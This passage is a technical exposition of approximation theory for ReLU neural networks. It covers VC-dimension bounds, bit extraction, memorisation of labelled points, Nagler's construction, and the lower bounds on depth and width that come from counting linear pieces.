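
2(2en)² · 2(en)⁴ = 16e⁶n⁶

patterns. This is smaller than 2^n once n reaches 46, so the method proves only that the VC dimension is at most 45. The proof aims at the right rate of growth for large networks and gives away large constants.

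### Weights and arithmetic steps

An older bound, which Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum published in 1995, covers many classifiers besides neural networks. Suppose that a classifier has W adjustable numbers and that its answer depends on q tests, each of which checks the sign of a polynomial of degree at most D. Then

VCdim ≤ 2W · log₂(8eDq).

The toy network needs five tests, which check the signs of w₁x, w₂x, w₁w₃x, w₂w₄x and (w₁w₃ + w₂w₄)x. These polynomials have degree at most 3, since x now counts as a variable. The formula gives a VC dimension of at most 66.

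For a program that uses additions, multiplications and comparisons, the bound on the VC dimension depends on the number of steps t. Each comparison can split the computation into two branches, so there are at most about 2^t different tests. Each multiplication at most doubles the degree, so the degree is at most 2^t. The bound depends on the logarithms of these two numbers, which grow at most linearly in t, so the VC dimension is at most of order W·t. Evaluating a ReLU network takes about W steps, which gives the W² limit behind the depth formula.

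Bartlett and colleagues sharpen this by noting that the computation branches only at the units. A network with U units has fewer than 2·3^U tests, each of degree at most U + 1, so its VC dimension is at most of order WU.

A fully connected network has about N²L weights and NL units. *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* combines the two bounds into

VCdim ≤ C · min{N²L² log(NL), N³L²}.

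The second expression is smaller when the width is below about the logarithm of the depth, so at fixed width the limit is of order L², with no logarithmic factor.

For a given number of weights, the limit is much higher for deep networks. A network of width 100 and depth 100 and a network of width 10 and depth 10,000 both have about a million weights. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the limit is 10^8 labels for the first network and 10^10 for the second.

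### Bit extraction

To memorise 10^10 labels, a million weights must each store about ten thousand labels on average. This is possible because weights are real numbers, which can have any number of binary digits. Bit extraction stores the labels in these digits and reads them out layer by layer.

For example, the labels plus, minus, plus, plus become the binary number 0.1011, which is 11/16. To read the first digit, the network has to decide whether the number is at least 1/2. The function

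T(x) = σ(16x - 7) - σ(16x - 8)

does this. It is 0 up to 7/16, rises to 1 at 8/16 and stays there. A four-digit number is a multiple of 1/16, so it never falls on the slope. The network then computes 2x - T(x), which removes the first digit and moves the others one place to the left.

| Layer | Number x | Digit T(x) | Remainder 2x - T(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1011 = 11/16 | 1 | 0.011 = 6/16 |
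| 2 | 0.011 = 6/16 | 0 | 0.11 = 12/16 |
| 3 | 0.11 = 12/16 | 1 | 0.1 = 8/16 |
| 4 | 0.1 = 8/16 | 1 | 0 |

Each layer needs two units for T and one to carry x forward, so the width doesn't depend on the number of digits. More digits require more layers and a steeper slope.

To shatter many points, the network stores k numbers with m digits each. Every input specifies an index j and a digit position i, with i given as a list that has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The first layer selects the j-th number, the following layers extract its digits b_1, …, b_m, and the last layers pick out b_i. They do this by adding the list to the digits, subtracting 1 from each sum and applying σ, which leaves b_i unchanged and sets all other positions to zero. The k numbers can store any k × m table of labels, so the network shatters km points.

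Bartlett, Maiorov and Meir, in *Almost Linear VC-Dimension Bounds for Piecewise Polynomial Networks* (1998), read out one digit at a time. With k of order W and m of order L, this gives a VC dimension of at least order WL. Bartlett and colleagues gain a logarithmic factor by reading r digits at once. They divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 2^r equal parts and use a small subnetwork for each part to detect whether the number lies in it. The part that contains the number determines its first r digits. Each block has five layers whatever the value of r, and 5·2^r + r + 1 units, so reading three digits requires 44 units. Doubling the number of subnetworks gains one more digit per block, and the VC dimension rises to order WL log(W/L).

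For a fully connected network, W/L is about N², so this lower bound becomes N²L² log N. By the bump argument, networks as accurate as Nagler's must also have a VC dimension of at least this order.

Bit extraction can't do better than this. To read the last bit of an m-bit whole number, a network has to tell odd numbers from even ones. The correct answer changes 2^m - 1 times as the input runs from 0 to 2^m - 1, so the network's graph needs about that many pieces. Bartlett and colleagues show that the number of pieces is at most of order (C·W/L)^L, which limits m to order L log(W/L). Since the network can store at most W numbers, it can store at most order WL log(W/L) bits in total this way.

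### Where the bounds still differ

The upper bound is of order min{N²L² log(NL), N³L²} and the lower bound is of order N²L² log N. The two agree if the depth is at most a fixed power of the width, because log(NL) is then at most a constant times log N. They also agree at fixed width, where both are of order L².

The upper and lower bounds differ when the width grows more slowly than any power of the depth. If N = log L, for example, the upper bound is larger by a factor of about log L / log log L. Ignoring constants, this factor is still below 7 at width 20 and depth 500 million. Nagler lists the corresponding approximation question as open: whether very large weights can improve the rate in this range.

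### Some points or every set of points?

The VC dimension concerns only one favourable set of points. In the bit-extraction network, each input encodes which number to select and which digit to read. Real data points don't encode this information, so memorising labels at any n given points might take a much larger network.

Without further conditions, the number of weights needed to memorise n labels grows linearly with n. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network able to shatter every set of n distinct points needs at least (n - 1)/2 weights. Order n weights are also enough, because the network can project the points onto a line on which they remain distinct and then draw a piecewise linear graph through the n required values.

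Sontag's result does not rule out smaller networks if the points are not too close together. Assume they lie in the unit ball and any two are at least δ apart. Park and colleagues (2021) were the first to use fewer than order n weights, with a construction that needs about n^(2/3). Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, reduced this to about √n. Their networks have width 12 and depth of order √(n log n), provided d is fixed and both 1/δ and the number of different labels grow at most polynomially in n.

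1. *Project.* A single unit maps the points to a line and scales them so that they are at least 2 apart. Their whole-number parts are then all different and can serve as addresses. The addresses are at most 10n²√(πd)/δ, so each has only order log n binary digits.
2. *Select a group.* The construction sorts the points and divides them into about √(n log n) groups of about √(n/log n) points. For each group it stores two long numbers, one with all the addresses and one with all the labels. A piecewise linear function that is constant on each group supplies the right pair of numbers.
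3. *Search the group.* The network extracts the addresses one after another and compares each with the input. When an address matches, the network outputs the corresponding label.

Suppose a group has points at 2.4, 5.3 and 8.9 with labels 1, 0 and 1. The addresses 2, 5 and 8 are 0010, 0101 and 1000 in binary, so the stored numbers are 001001011000 and 101. For the input 5.3, the first address doesn't match, the second does, and the network outputs the second label, 0.

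The selection and the search each take about √n layers, up to logarithmic factors. More groups would add layers to the selection, and larger groups would add layers to the search.

The VC dimension is at most of order W², so shattering even one favourable set of n points takes at least order √n weights. Memorising every well-separated set of n points takes at most about √(log n) times as many. Vardi and colleagues prove that this extra factor is unavoidable when the number of different labels grows like a power of n. With so few weights, each one needs about √(n log n) bits.

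The saving also depends on having finitely many labels. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, explain why arbitrary real labels require at least n weights. The possible lists of n labels fill an n-dimensional region, while the lists that a network with W weights can produce form a set of dimension at most W. Fitting the labels approximately takes far fewer weights. Vardi and colleagues round real labels to multiples of ε, which gives about 1/ε different labels, and the size of the network then grows only with log(1/ε) as ε shrinks.

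### Points that are very close together

Siegel (2024) proved in *Sharp Lower Bounds on Interpolation by Deep ReLU Neural Networks* that a network needs at least n/6 weights to memorise every set of n labelled points when the allowed separation δ is below e^(-cn) for a certain constant c.

The proof again counts sign patterns. Place T points on [0,1] with spacing δ = 1/T. Choose n/2 separate pairs of neighbouring points, and require a plus at the left point and a minus at the right point of each pair. There are at least (T/4)^(n/2)/(n/2)! ways to choose the pairs. A ReLU network's output changes sign at most 3(2N)^L times, so each sign pattern on the grid can satisfy only a limited number of these choices. Satisfying them all takes at least

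(T / (12(2N)^L))^(n/2)

different sign patterns.

Warren's theorem gives an upper bound on the number of patterns that grows like T^W as a function of T. When T is exponentially large in n, the powers of T dominate the other factors, and comparing T^(n/2) with T^W shows that W must be at least of order n. The factor 1/6 accounts for the terms this comparison omits.

Yang and Yang cover the range between these two cases. For networks of fixed width and two labels, their bounds give the following orders of depth.

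| Smallest separation δ | Depth that is necessary | Depth that is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| a power of 1/n | n^(1/2) | (n log n)^(1/2) |
| e^(-√n) | n^(1/2) | n^(3/4) |
| e^(-n^(3/4)) | n^(3/4) | n^(7/8) |
| e^(-cn) | n | n |

In general, when log(1/δ) is at most of order n, depth of order √n + log(1/δ) is necessary and depth of order √(n log(1/δ)) is sufficient. The second row has the same necessary depth as the first, so the bounds don't settle whether a separation of e^(-√n) makes memorisation harder.

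Yang and Yang also show how to trade depth for width. Vardi and colleagues had already built shallower networks by placing many narrow ones side by side. To reach depth L up to logarithms, they divide the n points into n/L² subsets and give each its own subnetwork. The full network has about n/L weights, which is optimal up to logarithms. But its width is N = n/L², so it memorises only about NL² labels, whereas the VC bound allows about N²L². The narrow networks aren't connected, which leaves most of the possible connections in each layer unused.

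Yang and Yang instead extract and compare several addresses at the same time. Their networks memorise every δ-separated set of n points with K different labels, and their width and depth satisfy

N²L² log N ≤ C · n · (log(1/δ) + log K).

When 1/δ and K both grow like powers of n, the width can grow like a small power of n. The logarithms then cancel, and N²L² is of order n. Yang and Yang prove that this order is optimal.

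### Which kind of memorisation does the bump argument use?

The bump argument uses the VC dimension, because it needs only one shattered set, the centres of a regular grid.

Requiring the network to memorise every well-separated set would not give a better bound for Hölder balls. The grid has n = M^d points at distance 1/M = n^(-1/d), which is a power of 1/n, so about √n weights are enough to memorise any assignment of signs to them. Using exponentially close points would not improve the bound either, because bumps that fit between them would have to be exponentially low to stay in the Hölder ball.

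In some other classes of functions, bumps can become narrower without becoming lower. One example is the class of functions on [0,1] whose total rise and fall is at most 1. A tent of height h adds 2h to this total however narrow it is, so a function in the class can have tents of height 1/(2n) at any n points, even exponentially close ones. An accurate network must then be able to shatter every set of n points, which requires order n weights.

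Siegel uses this idea for functions on a bounded region in d dimensions whose derivatives of order d have bounded average size. For every ReLU architecture, the worst-case uniform error is at least of order 1/W. If the derivatives of order d are instead bounded everywhere, deep networks of fixed width achieve an error of order 1/W².

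## How many layers does a network of fixed width need?

An architecture that comes within ε of every function in the Hölder ball has a VC dimension of at least order ε^(-d/s). A ReLU architecture of width N and depth L has a VC dimension of at most order min{N²L² log(NL), N³L²}. An accurate network must therefore satisfy both

N²L² log(NL) ≥ c₁ · ε^(-d/s) and N³L² ≥ c₁ · ε^(-d/s),

with a constant c₁ > 0 that depends only on d and s. Solving the second inequality for L gives the depth bound for fixed width:

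L ≥ c(N) · ε^(-d/(2s)), where c(N) = √c₁ · N^(-3/2).

The first inequality is slightly weaker at fixed width because it has a factor of √(log L) in the denominator. But it is stronger for wide networks because its bound on the depth decreases only as 1/N, ignoring the logarithm.

The table gives the power ε^(-d/(2s)) with all constants omitted. Halving ε multiplies it by 2^(d/(2s)).

| Dimension d | Smoothness s | Depth scale at ε = 0.1 | Depth scale at ε = 0.01 | Factor when ε is halved |
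|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 10^4 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 10^5 | 10^10 | 32 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 100 | 2 |

If the width is at most d, no depth is enough once ε is small. In one dimension, a network of width 1 applies one monotone function after another, so its output is monotone and can't closely approximate a tent function. Hanin and Sellke proved in 2017 that, for any d, ReLU networks of a given width can approximate every continuous function of d variables if and only if the width is at least d + 1.

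### From exponents to layer counts

The powers in the table are not layer counts, and the constants matter a great deal. Take Lipschitz functions of ten variables and networks of width 30. Each hidden layer after the first has 30² + 30 = 930 weights. Counting sign patterns layer by layer then shows that a network with L layers can shatter n points only if, roughly,

n ≤ 465 · L² · log₂(2en).

At ε = 0.1, the slope-1 pyramids require the network to shatter 4^10 points, about a million, which takes at least ten layers. At ε = 0.01, they require it to shatter 49^10 points, about 8 × 10^16, which takes at least 1.7 million layers. These proven minimums are far below the corresponding powers of ε in the table, 10^5 and 10^10, but they rise just as steeply. The true minimum may be higher, since both halves of the proof lose constant factors.

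### The original bounds on the number of weights

The depth bound grew out of a 2017 result by Yarotsky, who proved for whole-number s that an architecture needs at least c · ε^(-d/(2s)) weights. His proof uses the bump argument, but the bumps have height 3ε and are either present or absent instead of upright or inverted, so a threshold at half their height replaces the comparison of signs. The proof also uses an upper bound of order W² on the VC dimension. At fixed width, his result gives the depth bound with a factor of N^(-2) instead of N^(-3/2).

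A second bound in the same paper, which Matus Telgarsky suggested, concerns networks whose depth grows slowly. If L is at most of order log^q(1/ε) for a fixed q, then

W ≥ c · ε^(-d/s) / log^(2q+1)(1/ε).

The proof uses a VC bound of order L²W log W, which is far below W² when L is small. So the exponent can fall below d/s only if the depth grows like a power of 1/ε.

Yarotsky also built networks with depth of order log(1/ε) and about ε^(-d/s) log(1/ε) weights, which is nearly optimal at that depth. For deeper networks, this left a wide gap between the construction and the general lower bound. With d/s = 4 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is of order 10^4 weights, while the construction uses more than 10^8.

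*Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (October 2026) repeats the argument for powers of ReLU and works out how the constants depend on d. Each bump is a product of d one-dimensional bumps. A derivative of order at most s acts on at most s of these factors, and the other factors are at most 1. The bumps can therefore have height a · M^(-s), where a depends on s but not on d, and the network needs at least on the order of (a/(3ε))^(d/(2s)) weights. This bound grows exponentially with d for any fixed ε below a/3, but is trivial for ε above a/3.

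### Depth for a given budget of weights

Suppose now that the designer has W weights and may arrange them in any shape. The VC dimension is at most of order WL log W, so an accurate network must satisfy

W · L · log W ≥ c · ε^(-d/s).

If the error is to shrink like W^(-p), we can put ε = W^(-p) and solve for the depth:

L ≥ c · W^(pd/s - 1) / log W.

For p = s/d, the power of W is zero, so the bound doesn't restrict the depth. For p = 2s/d, the depth must be nearly proportional to W, which forces most of the network to be narrow. No larger p is possible, because the VC dimension is at most of order W².

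The table shows the trade for a million weights and d/s = 4, without constants or logarithms.

| Error rate | Error with W = 10^6 | Depth scale |
|---|---|---|
| W^(-1/4) | 0.03 | no growth required |
| W^(-5/16) | 0.013 | 32 |
| W^(-3/8) | 0.006 | 1,000 |
| W^(-7/16) | 0.0024 | 32,000 |
| W^(-1/2) | 0.001 | 10^6 |

*Approximation of Analytic Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes that width N and depth L enter the approximation rates symmetrically for all the usual classes of finite smoothness. Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, while doubling the width quadruples it. For a fixed number of weights, using them to add layers rather than width therefore gives the most accuracy.

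### The phase diagram

The rates between s/d and 2s/d are achievable, though lower bounds alone don't establish this. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, proved it for s at most 1. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, extended the result to every s > 0. They describe the possible rates with a phase diagram, a chart whose regions are separated by the lines p = s/d and p = 2s/d.

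- *At p = s/d*, networks with order log W layers suffice, and the weights can vary continuously with the target.
- *For p above s/d and up to 2s/d*, the weights must jump as the target changes, and the depth must grow at least like W^(pd/s - 1)/log W. Depth of order W^(pd/s - 1) is enough.
- *For p above 2s/d*, no ReLU network achieves the rate.

The upper boundary comes from the construction, in which the network divides the cube into about ε^(-d/s) small cells and groups neighbouring cells into patches. For each patch, it stores a description of all the cells as the digits of one weight. To evaluate an input, it selects the weight for the input's patch and decodes the digits layer by layer until it reaches the input's cell.

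Suppose there are a million cells, as for Lipschitz functions of three variables at ε = 0.01. With 10,000 patches of 100 cells, the network needs about 10,000 weights for storage and about 100 layers for reading. With 1,000 patches of 1,000 cells, it needs about 1,000 of each. Larger patches don't help further. With 100 patches of 10,000 cells, storage takes only 100 weights, but reading takes 10,000 layers, each with its own weights. The total number of weights is smallest when the number of patches equals the number of cells per patch. Both are then the square root of the number of cells, which is the square root in the depth bound, and each storage weight holds on the order of 1,000 bits.

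For rates strictly between the two lines, Yarotsky's 2018 networks have two parts. A shallow part with many parallel blocks finds the patch and its stored number, and a narrow part of depth W^(pd-1) (for s = 1) decodes the number. As p rises to 2/d, the narrow part grows until it takes up a fixed share of all the weights. At p = 2/d, the shallow part can also be rearranged into a long narrow network without changing the order of the depth, and a plain fully connected network of width 2d + 10 can do the whole computation.

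### Closing the gap

Yarotsky approximated the target in two passes. The first interpolates it on a coarse grid with about W cells, which gives an error of order W^(-1/d) for Lipschitz functions. The second approximates the remaining error in each patch by the closest match from a finite list of shapes, and encodes that match in one weight. This lowers the error to order W^(-2/d). The result extends to every continuous function, with a rate that depends on how much the function can change over short distances.

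A list of shapes is too crude for smoother targets, so Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk store Taylor coefficients. They show that the plain architecture of width 2d + 10 works for every s, with an error of order (L/log L)^(-2s/d). The same architecture therefore achieves nearly the best rate even when the smoothness of the targets is unknown. Kohler and Langer removed the logarithm at fixed width in 2021. Siegel later proved the same rate for Sobolev and Besov balls, using networks whose width Yang gives as 25d + 31. Together with the lower bound, these results determine the required depth at fixed width up to constants.

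A harder problem was to find the best error for every combination of width and depth. Lu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Network Approximation for Smooth Functions*, gave the first such result for whole-number s, with explicit constants:

error ≤ 85 · (s + 1)^d · 8^s · (NL)^(-2s/d).

The networks have width of order N log N and depth of order L log L. For s = 2 and d = 10, the constant in the error bound is about 320 million. A network that always outputs zero has an error of at most 1, so the bound is useful only when NL exceeds about 2 × 10^21. The rate is nearly optimal, but the theorem doesn't help in choosing the size of a practical network.

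In *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth*, Shen, Yang and Zhang found the exact rate for s up to 1, with explicit constants and a log N factor that earlier constructions lacked. For Lipschitz functions on a square, their theorem guarantees an error of 0.01 with width 729 and about 204,000 layers, even though the power ε^(-d/(2s)) is only 100.

Yang's construction covers every s and avoids the logarithmic overhead in width and depth, but its rate again lacks the factor log N. The weights in both of these constructions grow exponentially with depth. Nagler and Langer reduced them to order N in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions* (2026), but their construction needs some extra depth when the network is very deep. In October 2026, Nagler removed the remaining losses for every s and d, using weights of at most 1 in absolute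 value.

The table lists the results up to constant factors.

| Work | Smoothness | Width | Depth | Largest weight | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarotsky, 2018 | s ≤ 1 | fixed | L | not tracked | L^(-2s/d) |
| Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk | all s | fixed | L | not tracked | (L/log L)^(-2s/d) |
| Lu and colleagues | whole s | N log N | L log L | not tracked | (NL)^(-2s/d) |
| Shen, Yang and Zhang | s ≤ 1 | N | L | exponential in L | (N²L² log N)^(-s/d) |
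| Yang | all s | N | L | at least exponential in L | (NL)^(-2s/d) |
| Nagler and Langer | all s | N | L + L√(log L/log N) | N | (NL)^(-2s/d) |
| Nagler | all s | N | L | 1 | (N²L² log N)^(-s/d) |

The factor log N lowers the error only slightly, by a factor of about 1.2 at width 1,000 and d/s = 10. At fixed width it is constant, so it doesn't affect how depth grows with accuracy. Its importance is theoretical, because including it makes the upper and lower bounds agree. Nagler uses metric entropy to prove that no network of width N and depth L can improve on the upper bound by more than a constant factor if its weights grow at most like a power of N.

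### How Nagler's network works

The network divides the unit cube into M^d cells, finds the cell that contains the input, looks up the Taylor polynomial for that cell and evaluates it. If the polynomials have degree m, the largest whole number strictly below s, the error is of order M^(-s), so the aim is to make M^d as large as N²L² log N.

**1. Locate the cell.** The network uses a staircase function to round each coordinate of x down to the nearest multiple of 1/M. Because a ReLU network is continuous, each step is a steep ramp inside a thin strip just before the cell border. Outside the strips, the rounding is exact. In one dimension, there are too many steps for a single staircase of this size, so the network uses one staircase to find a large interval and a second to find the cell inside it.

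**2. Retrieve the coefficients.** A Taylor polynomial of degree m in d variables has (d + m)!/(d! m!) coefficients, a fixed number. The network needs a table for each coefficient, with one entry per cell. It can store N²L long numbers and read about L log N digits from each by bit extraction, for a total of N²L² log N digits. This equals the number of cells, so each entry can use only a fixed number of digits.

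To read the first of k binary digits, a network must separate 0.0111… from 0.1000…, which requires a ramp with a slope of about 2^k. This is why the weights in earlier constructions grew exponentially with depth. Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei avoided this in 2024 by writing the zeros and ones in base 3. A number whose first digit is 0 is then at most 1/6, and one whose first digit is 1 is at least 1/3. The function σ(6x - 1) - σ(6x - 2) rises from 0 to 1 between these two values, and its slope is 6 however many digits follow. Nagler uses larger bases in the same way, always leaving the highest digit unused.

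**3. Compressing the coefficients.** A coefficient of order k multiplies a product of k distances, each at most 1/M, so an accuracy of M^(-(s-k)) is enough. Storing the coefficients separately would still take about log M digits for each one. Because neighbouring cells have similar coefficients, the network can instead store the changes between them.

This is easy for s up to 1, because neighbouring values differ by at most about M^(-s), which is also the accuracy required. If we round the values to multiples of this amount, they change by -1, 0 or 1 multiples from one cell to the next, so one digit records each change. Shen, Yang and Zhang already used this method.

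Storing the differences between neighbouring values fails for s = 2, because a difference can be as large as 1/M, which is M times the required accuracy of 1/M². Nagler instead stores higher-order differences. The second difference is the change from one first difference to the next, and for s = 2 it is at most of order 1/M². The function x²/2 on a grid with M = 10 is an example.

| x | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
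|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.08 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| In units of 1/M² = 0.01, rounded down | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 18 |
| First difference | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | |
| Second difference | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | | |

On a grid with M = 1,000, the first differences would reach about 1,000, but the second differences would still be 0 or 2. Given the first value, the first of the first differences and all the second differences, the network can recover every value by repeated addition. For general s, it stores differences of order m + 1 for the function values and of order m + 1 - k for the coefficients of order k. The rounded differences lie in a range that depends only on s, so each takes one digit in a suitable base.

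Adding up a long block in one step would require very large coefficients, so the network processes about log N positions at a time and passes the current value and its lower-order differences to the next group of layers.

In two or more dimensions the table has rows, and a list that goes through them one after another jumps wherever a new row begins, so the differences there are no longer small. Reordering the cells can't prevent this. For example, the values of f(x) = x₁ on the grid are multiples of 1/M, so if all second differences were much smaller than 1/M, they would have to be zero. The list would then be constant or never repeat a value, but each value of x₁ occurs at M^(d-1) grid points. Nagler instead inserts a gap after each row and fills it with a smooth curve that matches the values, slopes and, where necessary, higher derivatives at both ends. This makes the list about twice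 as long, which changes only the constants.

**4. Evaluate the polynomial.** The network builds products from squares, using

uv = 2((u + v)/2)² - u²/2 - v²/2,

and squares from tents. If τ₁ is the tent function on [0,1] and τ_j has 2^(j-1) teeth, then

x² ≈ x - τ₁(x)/4 - τ₂(x)/16 - … - τ_r(x)/4^r,

with an error of at most 4^(-r-1). Each further tent takes a fixed number of units and divides the error by four. With width N and depth L, the error of a product is of order N^(-L), so this step uses only a small part of the network's capacity.

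An error of M^(-(s-k)) in a coefficient of order k is multiplied by distances whose product has size M^(-k), so it contributes M^(-s), the same order as the error of the Taylor polynomial itself.

**5. A median corrects errors near the borders.** Inside the thin strips the rounding is wrong, and the network may retrieve meaningless coefficients. Thinner strips would be enough to control the average error, but not the uniform error. The network therefore evaluates the approximation at 2d + 1 points along a short diagonal line through the input, spaced so that at most one point falls into a strip in each coordinate. At most d values can then be wrong, so the median always lies between two correct values. The points are so close together that the target hardly changes between them.

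Earlier constructions took medians one coordinate at a time, which multiplied the width by 3^d. In ten dimensions that means 59,049 copies of the network, whereas the diagonal method needs 21. Partly for this reason, all the constants in Nagler's theorem grow at most polynomially with d for fixed s.

At this stage the weights may still be as large as order N. A final step rescales each layer and adds layers at the end to restore the lost factor. This reduces every weight to at most 1 and changes the width and depth only by constant factors. Some of the weights still have about L log N digits, however.

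### Very deep networks with large weights

Nagler's lower bound assumes that the weights grow at most like a power of N. For larger weights, the VC argument still matches the error of Nagler's networks when the width is fixed or L is at most a fixed power of N, the cases where the upper and lower bounds on the VC dimension agree. Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Tradeoffs Between Network Size and Parameter Magnitude in Neural Approximation* that arbitrarily large ReLU weights also can't replace growing width at fixed depth. It remains open whether unbounded weights help when the width grows but log L is much larger than log N.

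Any gain from larger weights would be small at realistic sizes. Ignoring constants, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 7 at width 20 and depth 500 million, so larger weights could reduce the depth by a factor of at most about 2.6, or the error by a factor of at most about 1.2 if d/s = 10. Shen, Yang and Zhang illustrate the unsettled region with widths between 1,000 and L^(1/100), a range that exists only if the network has at least 10^300 layers.

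A proof that the VC dimension is at most of order N²L² log N would show that Nagler's rate is optimal for all weights. A larger VC dimension would leave open whether the rate can be improved, because it does not guarantee better approximation.

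## How deep must a network be if its width can grow?

If the width may grow as ε shrinks, the depth does not have to. For each smoothness s and dimension d, a fixed number of layers is enough for every accuracy. Nagler's theorem allows any combination of width and depth, so we can hold the depth fixed. The uniform error is then of order (N² log N)^(-s/d), and for small ε the network needs a width of order

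N ≍ ε^(-d/(2s)) / √(log(1/ε)).

No network of fixed depth can reach accuracy ε with a width of smaller order. For constant L, the VC-dimension condition N²L² log(NL) ≥ c₁ · ε^(-d/s) requires N² log N to be at least of order ε^(-d/s), which gives the same width. The width required at fixed depth therefore has the same exponent, d/(2s), as the depth required of narrow networks, so it is still subject to the curse of dimensionality.

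### How a fixed number of layers can be enough

Yarotsky's 2017 networks had depth of order log(1/ε). Petersen and Voigtlaender (2017), in *Optimal approximation of piecewise smooth functions using deep ReLU neural networks*, showed that depth does not have to grow as ε shrinks if the error is averaged. Their networks have at most (2 + ⌈log₂ s⌉)(11 + s/d) layers, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and on the order of ε^(-d/s) nonzero weights. For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, this bound gives at most 22 layers at any accuracy.

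Yarotsky makes multiplication more accurate by adding layers, whereas Petersen and Voigtlaender add units and keep the number of layers fixed. They also measure error as an average, so they can ignore thin strips along the cell borders. A fixed number of layers can then switch a polynomial on inside its cell and off outside.

For uniform error and s up to 1, *Optimal Approximation Rate of ReLU Networks in terms of Width and Depth* gives an explicit depth of 29 + 2d hidden layers. On the interval [0,1], a network with 31 hidden layers and W weights approximates Lipschitz functions with an error of order 1/(W log W). Piecewise linear interpolation achieves only order 1/W, so bit extraction reduces the error by a logarithmic factor even at fixed depth.

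In Nagler's construction for general s, a fixed number of layers can retrieve the Taylor coefficients, but evaluating the polynomials takes more layers for smoother functions. With k layers of width N, a network can approximate a product with an error of order N^(-k). The overall error must be about N^(-2s/d), so evaluating the polynomials takes about 2s/d layers.

### Deep and narrow, or shallow and wide

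For Lipschitz functions of ten variables, an accuracy of ε = 0.01 gives ε^(-d/s) = 10^20. The table shows three networks that reach this accuracy, with all constants omitted.

| Shape | Width | Hidden layers | Units | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep and narrow | fixed | 10^10 | 10^10 | 10^10 |
| In between | 10^5 | 3 × 10^4 | 3 × 10^9 | 3 × 10^14 |
| Shallow and wide | 2 × 10^9 | fixed | 2 × 10^9 | 5 × 10^18 |

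The number of units hardly changes, but the number of weights rises by a factor of about 500 million, because every unit in a wide layer connects to every unit in the next. Each network has to store about 10^20 digits, which is ten billion per weight in the deep network and about 20 per weight in the wide one. The wide network loses the saving in weights that depth makes possible, but its weights are simpler and it computes its output in a fixed number of steps.

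The constants again matter a great deal. With the explicit constants of Shen, Yang and Zhang, the shallow network has 49 hidden layers and a width of about 3 × 10^28.

### Counting linear pieces

A network may still need some depth when its width grows, and the number of linear pieces in its graph gives a lower bound on this depth.

Consider a ReLU network with a single input. Each first-layer unit has at most one corner, so the N corners cut the line into at most N + 1 intervals on which every unit is linear. On each of these intervals, a second-layer unit receives a linear function, which crosses zero at most once. The N units of the second layer therefore add at most N corners per interval and multiply the number of intervals by at most N + 1. After L layers the output has at most

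(N + 1)^L ≤ (2N)^L

linear pieces. Extra width raises the base of this power, while extra depth raises the exponent.

Now let the target be x² on [0,1]. On an interval of length h, the best straight line misses x² by h²/8. If the error is at most ε, no piece can be longer than √(8ε), so the graph needs at least (8ε)^(-1/2) pieces. Hence (N + 1)^L ≥ (8ε)^(-1/2), or

L ≥ log(1/(8ε)) / (2 log(N + 1)).

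For ε = 10^(-6), the graph needs at least 354 pieces, so a network of width 10 needs at least three layers, and a network with a single hidden layer needs at least 353 units. For ε = 10^(-12), these minimums rise to six layers and more than 350,000 units.

At fixed width, depth of order log(1/ε) also suffices, because a network of that depth can compute the sum of tent functions that approximates x² to accuracy ε.

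Yarotsky's 2017 theorem on fixed-depth networks extends this argument to every nonlinear function f with continuous second derivatives. Such a function is strictly convex or strictly concave along some line segment in the cube. Restricting the network to this segment gives a network with one input, the same depth and no more units. Yarotsky allows connections that skip layers, so the total number of units U replaces the width in the piece count. If the segment has length 2 and the second derivative along it is at least c₁ in size, some piece is at least 2(2U)^(-L) long, and on that piece

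ε ≥ (c₁/4) · (2U)^(-2L).

Solving for U, the number of units, gives a bound of order ε^(-1/(2L)). With two hidden layers (L = 2), making the error ε 10,000 times smaller multiplies this bound by ten.

*Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2016) proves a similar result for averaged error. Networks whose depth and width are both polynomial in log(1/ε) can approximate a wide family of twice-differentiable functions to error ε, but constant-depth networks need a width that grows like a power of 1/ε.

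For x², switching from uniform to root-mean-square error changes the lower bound only by a constant factor. The best line on an interval of length h has an integrated squared error of h⁵/180. With K pieces, the total is smallest when they all have length 1/K, so the root-mean-square error is at least K^(-2)/√180, compared with K^(-2)/8 for the uniform error.

Counting pieces can give a much larger lower bound on depth when the target oscillates more rapidly, as Telgarsky's sawtooth does. This function, the tent function composed n times, alternates between 0 and 1 at 2^n + 1 evenly spaced points. A network whose error stays below 1/2 must cross the level 1/2 between every two neighbouring points, so it needs 2^n pieces and L ≥ n / log₂(N + 1). For n = 1,000, a network of width 2 with 1,000 layers represents the sawtooth exactly, while a network a million units wide still needs at least 51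 layers. Telgarsky proved in 2016 that networks of width polynomial in n need depth of order n/log n even when the error is averaged.

These sawtooth functions are not in a Hölder ball of fixed size, because their slopes reach 2^n. If we scale them down to slope 1, the teeth are only 2^(-n) high. An approximation with error ε has to reproduce the teeth only when ε is below about 2^(-n), so the depth n is again of order log(1/ε).

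### A minimum depth of order s/d

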